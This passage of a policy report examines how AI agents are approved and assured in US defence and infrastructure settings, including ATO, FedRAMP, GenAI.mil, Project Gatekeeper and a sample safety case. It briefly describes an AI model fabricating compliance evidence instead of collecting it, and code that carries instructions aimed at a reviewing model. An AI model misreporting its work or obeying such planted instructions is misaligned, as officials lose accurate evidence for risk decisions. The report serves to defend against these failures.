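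They also demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has four integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows between one failure in 100 uses and one in ten. Level 4 allows between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and requires much stricter development methods.

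Someone other than the supplier normally checks the evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, calls independent assessment a core requirement of military and safety-critical systems because it establishes that the system is uncompromised and fit for its purpose. She thought the commercial models the Pentagon had bought would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical military support. Somebody would still have to set a threshold for a help desk, though it might reasonably be lower.

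General-purpose language models fit this tradition poorly. A tester can check a shutdown system against a specification, such as "close the valve within two seconds if the pressure exceeds 10 bar". The developer of a language model cannot write a comparable specification, because customers decide later how to use the model. No set of test tickets covers everything people might write, and the supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name.

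The problem is smaller for the agent as a whole, because the company can specify that no reset happens until the account's owner has proved their identity, and can test the checking program against that rule. The older methods become more useful as the safety argument relies less on the model.

### Authority to operate

A system on a US government network needs an authority to operate (ATO), an official's formal acceptance of the risk of running it. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the military process. Staff rate how much harm would follow if the system leaked or corrupted data, or stopped working. They choose security controls to match that rating, put them in place and have an assessor test them. The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and staff watch for later changes.

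The Department of Defense's *ATO 101* explains that some software can skip the full approval process. Staff can instead assess it and bring it inside the boundary of a system that already has approval. This is sensible for a text editor but less suitable for an AI connector, which can change what the surrounding system can do.

The military process covers some risks specific to AI. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* lists security priorities for both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. The guide accompanies a separate toolkit on responsible AI, so a security review alone would not complete the department's checks.

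Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the results. Each agency still decides for itself whether to operate a service. *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, by the consultancy Elevate Consult, describes the 2026 rules, under which the older route requires roughly 156, 323 or 410 controls, depending on the service's class. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces the fixed set of controls with security indicators and machine-readable evidence, but it is not open to services in the highest class.

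FedRAMP's 2024 *DRAFT Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* states that these approvals consider the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, but do not certify "the nature or quality of the functionality". Each agency has to evaluate that for itself.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a fast track for conversational AI "designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers" (GSA (2025)). To qualify, a service must meet five criteria, none of which concerns how the model behaves. It must offer business features such as single sign-on, protect customer data, be on a government purchasing schedule, and be able to meet FedRAMP's 20x requirements within two months. It must also have either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's Chief Information Officers Council.

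This gives some support to the critics' claim about low-risk labels, since routine use helps a product reach the front of the queue. However, the product must still pass the security assessment. FedRAMP does not claim that this assessment covers the product's behaviour, but there is a risk that an agency will treat the approval as if it covered behaviour too.

### Agents inside an approved environment

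GenAI.mil's models are cleared at Impact Level 5, which Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) describes as a Pentagon cloud-security standard. Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the military ChatGPT received approval after months of security testing. That testing came before staff could build anything with it.

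The agents that staff had already built with Google's Agent Designer also have an authorization to operate (ATO) at Impact Level 5. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that this demonstrates "rigorous security controls for handling DoW information", within a framework that sets clear operational boundaries. This claim is about protecting information and does not establish that a particular agent follows the right procedure or ignores instructions hidden in a document.

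It also probably wasn't practical to assess the agents one by one. Staff built 103,000 in the first five weeks, and spending just an hour reviewing each would have taken about 515 people working full-time for those five weeks. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the later total at more than half a million.

Approving the environment can still be enough for many of these agents. If the platform gives an agent no way to change other systems, a badly designed one can do little harm beyond producing a bad draft. Approval of the environment would not be enough for an agent that gained a connector to the account system. A public list of the connectors that Agent Designer allows, and of who approves new ones, would largely show which case applies.

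The military services add their own conditions. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Navy staff may not enter health records or personally identifiable information, even though the platform is approved for sensitive unclassified data. The Marine Corps warns that outputs may be wrong, biased or incomplete, and requires users to verify them independently, according to *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026). This leaves the final check to users who may not have the time or the source documents to do it.

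A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 comes closer to assurance. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that each part of the department must decide the risk and mitigation requirements for each use of an AI-enabled capability. Staff must check before deployment that the capability's performance and safeguards are good enough, and keep monitoring its performance afterwards. Software teams must also keep a record, much like a bill of materials, of the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

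The instruction is mainly about software development. It is unclear whether an agent that a clerk builds in an afternoon counts as an AI-enabled capability. If it does, the department needs a very large number of risk assessments.

### One tool and two authorities

On 17 April 2025 the US Army blocked access on its networks to NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot developed by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Gabriel Chiulli, then a technology chief in the Army's cloud agency, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the decision was his. The Air Force declined to comment, so nearly all the public explanation comes from the Army.

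An Army survey had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways Chiulli thought would put Army data at risk. He also found NIPRGPT's instructions to users confusing, although the magazine could not check this. He thought better guidance would not have been enough, because "Soldiers will soldier". He did not describe a specific flaw in the software. The Army also needed to keep records of AI use in case someone requested them under freedom of information law, and it worried about cost because the Air Force was providing the tool for free and might stop.

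The two services could disagree because Pentagon policy encourages but does not require them to accept each other's approvals, a practice called reciprocity. A former Air Force adviser called the block unusual but not unheard of. John Weiler, a campaigner for procurement reform, said he had seen nothing like it in 35 years.

The disagreement is easier to understand in terms of assurance, because the Air Force was running an experiment while Chiulli was considering everyday work with real Army data. A tool can be safe enough for an experiment but not for everyday work, so automatic reciprocity would have hidden a real difference. But Chiulli's worry about future costs has little to do with safety, and within weeks the Army had introduced its own platform, built on the commercial product Ask Sage. Without a published comparison of the evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision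 was about risk.

Repeated assessments are expensive, and conflicting rules confuse people who work across services. The Navy has since ordered all its organisations to move to the shared GenAI.mil platform. This reduces the number of separate judgements, but one mistaken judgement can affect far more people.

### AI agents that write the approval paperwork

The Pentagon is testing AI agents on its software authorisation process. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in summer 2026 that an authorisation to operate can take two years, by which time the software may be out of date. He wants generative AI to do many of the compliance tasks so people no longer "type out massive pages of documents every time", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.

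Chiulli, now the Army's acting chief information officer, leads a related Army project called Gatekeeper. Suppliers submit their code to the Army's testing system, which scans it and produces evidence for ATO. MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval* reports that officials will still make the final decision about risk. The platform opened on 23 October 2026. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the Army's plan to add leading AI models soon. Chiulli hopes a company will be able to submit code and get a "green check mark" within minutes.

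There are good reasons to automate some of this work. A two-year wait can leave staff using old software with known flaws. Much of an ATO file consists of facts a program could collect directly, such as which ports are open, and a tired employee copying them by hand will make mistakes. Early feedback also lets a supplier fix problems before the Army buys the product. David Wright, an architect at the Army's software centre, says the aim is "not to lessen the security requirements".

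The strongest worry is that a model will write evidence instead of collecting it. Suppose an authorization to operate (ATO) file contains 300 statements about a system, and an AI agent gets six of them (2%) wrong. An official who checks 30 statements at random has about a 53% chance of finding none of the errors. If the same model wrote the software, described it and reviewed the description, it could make the same mistake at each step. Code under review could also contain an instruction aimed at the model reviewing it.

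Suppliers in the Gatekeeper design bring their own access keys for the AI models, so a supplier might be able to choose a lenient model. They might also resubmit code until it passes, which is helpful when they are fixing flaws but harmful if they only learn what the scanner misses. The Army could reduce both problems by choosing the models for the final check and keeping some tests secret.

In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. Producing such documents faster, as AI now allows, would not have helped, because those preparing them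 needed to look for the hazard.

The Pentagon's September instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Treating AI-written evidence for an ATO the same way would be consistent, but the political pressure is in the other direction. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes Pete Hegseth as saying that barriers to authorisation and testing are now "operational risks". Stanley describes a general strategy of getting technology to 80%, trying it out and fixing what breaks. That may be fine for a drafting tool, but a mistake by an agent that controls accounts may be hard to reverse.

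### Standards and legal duties

Outside the ATO process, an organisation can follow guidance from the US standards agency NIST, the British government or the European standards body ETSI. Infrastructure operators and some suppliers also have legal duties. The table covers the main ones.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays for AI | Apparently still in draft, after a concept paper in August 2025 | Which government security controls suit assistants, agents and groups of agents | Whether an agent does its job correctly |
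| NIST cyber profile for AI | Apparently still in draft, after a first version in December 2025 | Protecting AI, using it for defence and preparing for attacks that use it | Pass marks for a particular system |
| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | Voluntary, published January 2025 | Security from design to retirement, in 13 principles | Errors with no security cause |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard, published early 2026 | The same principles as more detailed requirements | How much evidence a particular use needs |
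| EU NIS2 Directive | In force, though several countries were late to adopt it | Operators' risk management, supplier security and incident reports | Tests specific to AI |
| EU AI Act | In force, but the relevant high-risk duties start in December 2027 | AI used as a safety component in services such as water and electricity | Most office AI, and military AI |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 | Security of software and devices sold in the EU | Many pure cloud services, and the permissions a customer grants |
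| UK NIS Regulations | In force since 2018 | Security and incident reporting by operators of essential services | Tests specific to AI |

A British bill introduced in November 2025 extends the UK duties to larger providers of managed IT services and lets regulators designate critical suppliers. Much of it depends on further regulations. The bill could matter more for back-office AI than a law about AI models, because the firm that runs a water company's help desk may hold more powerful accounts than anyone at the water company.

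Model updates are one of the hardest problems for a buyer. Under the UK code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. They should also help customers evaluate changes, for example by giving them early access. The code is voluntary, so a customer cannot force a supplier to follow it, but it can copy these terms into a contract.

How the EU AI Act treats a system depends heavily on the system's intended use. A program that controls water pressure may count as a safety component, but an AI agent that handles IT tickets normally does not, even if it can reset the password of the engineer who controls the pressure. NIS2 still requires the operator to manage the risk from that agent, but leaves it to the operator to recognise that risk.

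### What infrastructure operators need

*SoK*, an August 2026 survey by the CSIRO researchers, argues that much AI security research assumes conditions that infrastructure operators do not have. Researchers often test a model offline, repeat the test as needed and know what the system includes. Operators run equipment continuously, get few chances to test, depend on old machines and suppliers' proprietary products, and cannot tolerate many false alarms.

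The researchers attribute the problem to four gaps. A technician cannot tell from principles such as "human oversight" when to switch an agent off. Many tools for tracking a model's origins or checking its behaviour are prototypes that may not work with old industrial equipment. Experiments leave out constraints, such as short maintenance windows, that determine whether a defence is usable. Overlapping frameworks can also make it unclear who is responsible for approving an update or reporting an incident.

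They propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would help in practice.

| Criterion | What researchers usually measure | What an operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | A detector's accuracy and speed | The time until someone has stopped the harm |
| Explainability and interpretability | Why a model produced an output | Enough information to accept, override or escalate it in time |
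| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to one kind of attack in a controlled test | Safety when an attacker combines several methods |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Signatures, inventories and records of origin | Those records, plus quick rollback and tests of behaviour |
| Incident response | Technical failures of the model | A plan covering data, prompts, permissions, suppliers and manual work |

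The first criterion shows how a good test result can mislead. Suppose a monitor detects a suspicious password reset within one second, but a technician sees the alert only after 25 minutes, then takes ten minutes to confirm it and five to suspend the agent. Containment takes about 40 minutes, during which the agent could make 13 resets under the limit of 20 an hour described earlier. A slower detector that suspended the agent automatically would allow fewer resets.

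On supply chains, the researchers stress that records of origin do not prove that a component behaves safely.

The survey synthesises published work and did not test the criteria at a water or power company. The researchers caution that the criteria are not a complete compliance framework. The criteria include no pass marks, so an operator still has to decide whether 40 minutes is acceptable. The mismatch is well argued and fits the studies of agent defences discussed earlier, which rarely involved a working organisation.

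### A safety case for the ticket agent

The water company can combine these ideas in a short safety case for the redesigned agent. The top claim is that the agent adds no significant risk to the water supply, provided the company uses it only to answer questions and reset ordinary staff passwords. The company's managers need to accept a definition of "no significant risk". Here it means that no single error or malicious ticket can give anyone access to the pump controls, and that staff can contain other harm within an hour.

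| Sub-claim | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the pump controls or the accounts of people who run them | A full list of its permissions, failed attempts to connect from its server to the control-room gateway, failed resets on all 60 protected accounts and a search for stray keys | A new connector, a changed permission or a control engineer missing from the protected list |
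| Harmful errors are rare among the tickets it handles | 3,000 trial tickets with no harmful error, and repeated attacks by testers who adapt to its defences | A silent model update, new instructions or a new type of ticket |
| Staff can stop the agent, undo its changes and work without it | A timed drill, a restored account and a day of manual work | The loss of a technician, an expired emergency account or a change to the logs |

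Testers can strengthen the evidence for the first sub-claim by replacing the model with a program designed to send the worst requests it can. If the checking program and the network still block every route to the controls, the result does not depend on the model behaving well.

Suppose the supplier replaces the model without notice. The 3,000 trial tickets are no longer good evidence, because the old model handled them. The other two sub-claims still stand, so the company could require human approval for resets while it repeats the trial. If a manager instead connects the agent to the maintenance database, the top claim no longer covers what the agent does. The connector should stay off until someone has revised the case.

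The company has to notice a silent update first. It could ask for a fixed model version and run 200 stored tickets every night, comparing the actions with the correct ones. If a new model got 5% of such tickets wrong, the test would almost certainly reveal it on the first night. If the model got 0.5% wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error would be:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

A rare error that matters only during an attack could escape for much longer.

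Several fairly strong sub-claims can also make a weaker whole. If the company is 95% confident in each of the three, and the top claim needs all of them, the doubts could add up to 15%:

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85

The company can therefore count on only 85% confidence in the top claim, unless it knows how the doubts are related. Even that figure holds only if the assurance case has not missed a hazard. An independent reviewer should spend most of the review looking for missed hazards, such as a technician copying the agent's answers into the repair schedule.

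### Who bears the cost

The people currently responsible for AI output do not always have the means to meet that responsibility. The Pentagon's instruction makes developers fully accountable for the code AI writes for them, and the Marine Corps makes users accountable for what they take from GenAI.mil. Neither group can inspect how the supplier trained the model.

It would be fairer for each party to pay for evidence about the part it controls. The supplier can test the model and announce changes to it, while the water company tests permissions, connections and recovery. Large buyers can insist on this. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that AI services approved for the Pentagon's proprietary software development must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. But a small water company probably has to accept the supplier's standard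 contract.

Small operators could share the work of assessing an agent. Suppose 40 companies use the same agent, and a full assessment takes 1,000 hours for the product and 100 hours for each company's own set-up. They would spend 44,000 hours working separately, but only 5,000 if they shared one product assessment. A mistake in the shared assessment would affect all 40 companies, so some of the hours saved should go to a second team that challenges it.

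Someone also has to pay for repeat tests after updates. If a supplier updates its model every month and each retest takes 50 hours, the total is 600 hours a year. A buyer that cannot afford this should choose a product that is updated less often, or give the agent so little access that most updates do not matter.

### Tiers based on access

An organisation could decide how much evidence it needs from what an agent can reach, instead of from the job it does.

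| Tier | What the agent can reach | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help articles and text the user supplies | A basic security check |
| 2 | Internal records, without changing them | Tests of what it can find, combine and leak |
| 3 | Records or ordinary accounts that staff can restore | A safety case, adaptive attacks and a recovery drill |
| 4 | Administrators' accounts, irreversible changes or a route to equipment | Independent review, with human approval for each action |

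This would address much of the complaint that "low-risk" tools escape scrutiny. A help assistant in tier 1 would move to tier 3 when someone connected it to the account system, even if its description stayed the same. The identity system could enforce the rule by blocking new permissions until the agent's file contained the required evidence.

Sorting agents into tiers would also save effort on the many with little access. Suppose a department has 100 agents and 2,000 hours for reviews. Splitting the time equally gives each agent 20 hours. If 70 agents are in tier 1, 20 in tier 2, eight in tier 3 and two in tier 4, the department could instead spend 2 hours on each tier 1 agent, 20 on each in tier 2, 100 on each in tier 3 and 330 on each in tier 4, for the same total. The two most dangerous agents would each get more than 16 times as much review time as under an equal split.

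However, an organisation may not know an agent's real access. PocketOS, for example, thought its token could only manage web addresses. Teams might also split one powerful agent into several that each qualify for a low tier, so assessors would have to count the agents' combined access.

Rating a tool only by its access also overlooks the harm that can result when people act on its output. Military Times reports that an Army corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. A tool that only drafts text would be in tier 1, although many people might act on the order. An assistant that labels pump repairs as urgent or routine would also be in tier 1, although people might act on its labels. Each tool should therefore get a second rating, based on who acts on its output and whether they check it, and the higher of the two ratings should determine what evidence is required.

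Under tiering by access, managers would still decide how much risk is acceptable and could grant exceptions. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive an internal tiering rule, so the rule would last only as long as the department's leaders wanted it. A rule in law would be harder to waive but slower to correct if the tiers were wrong.
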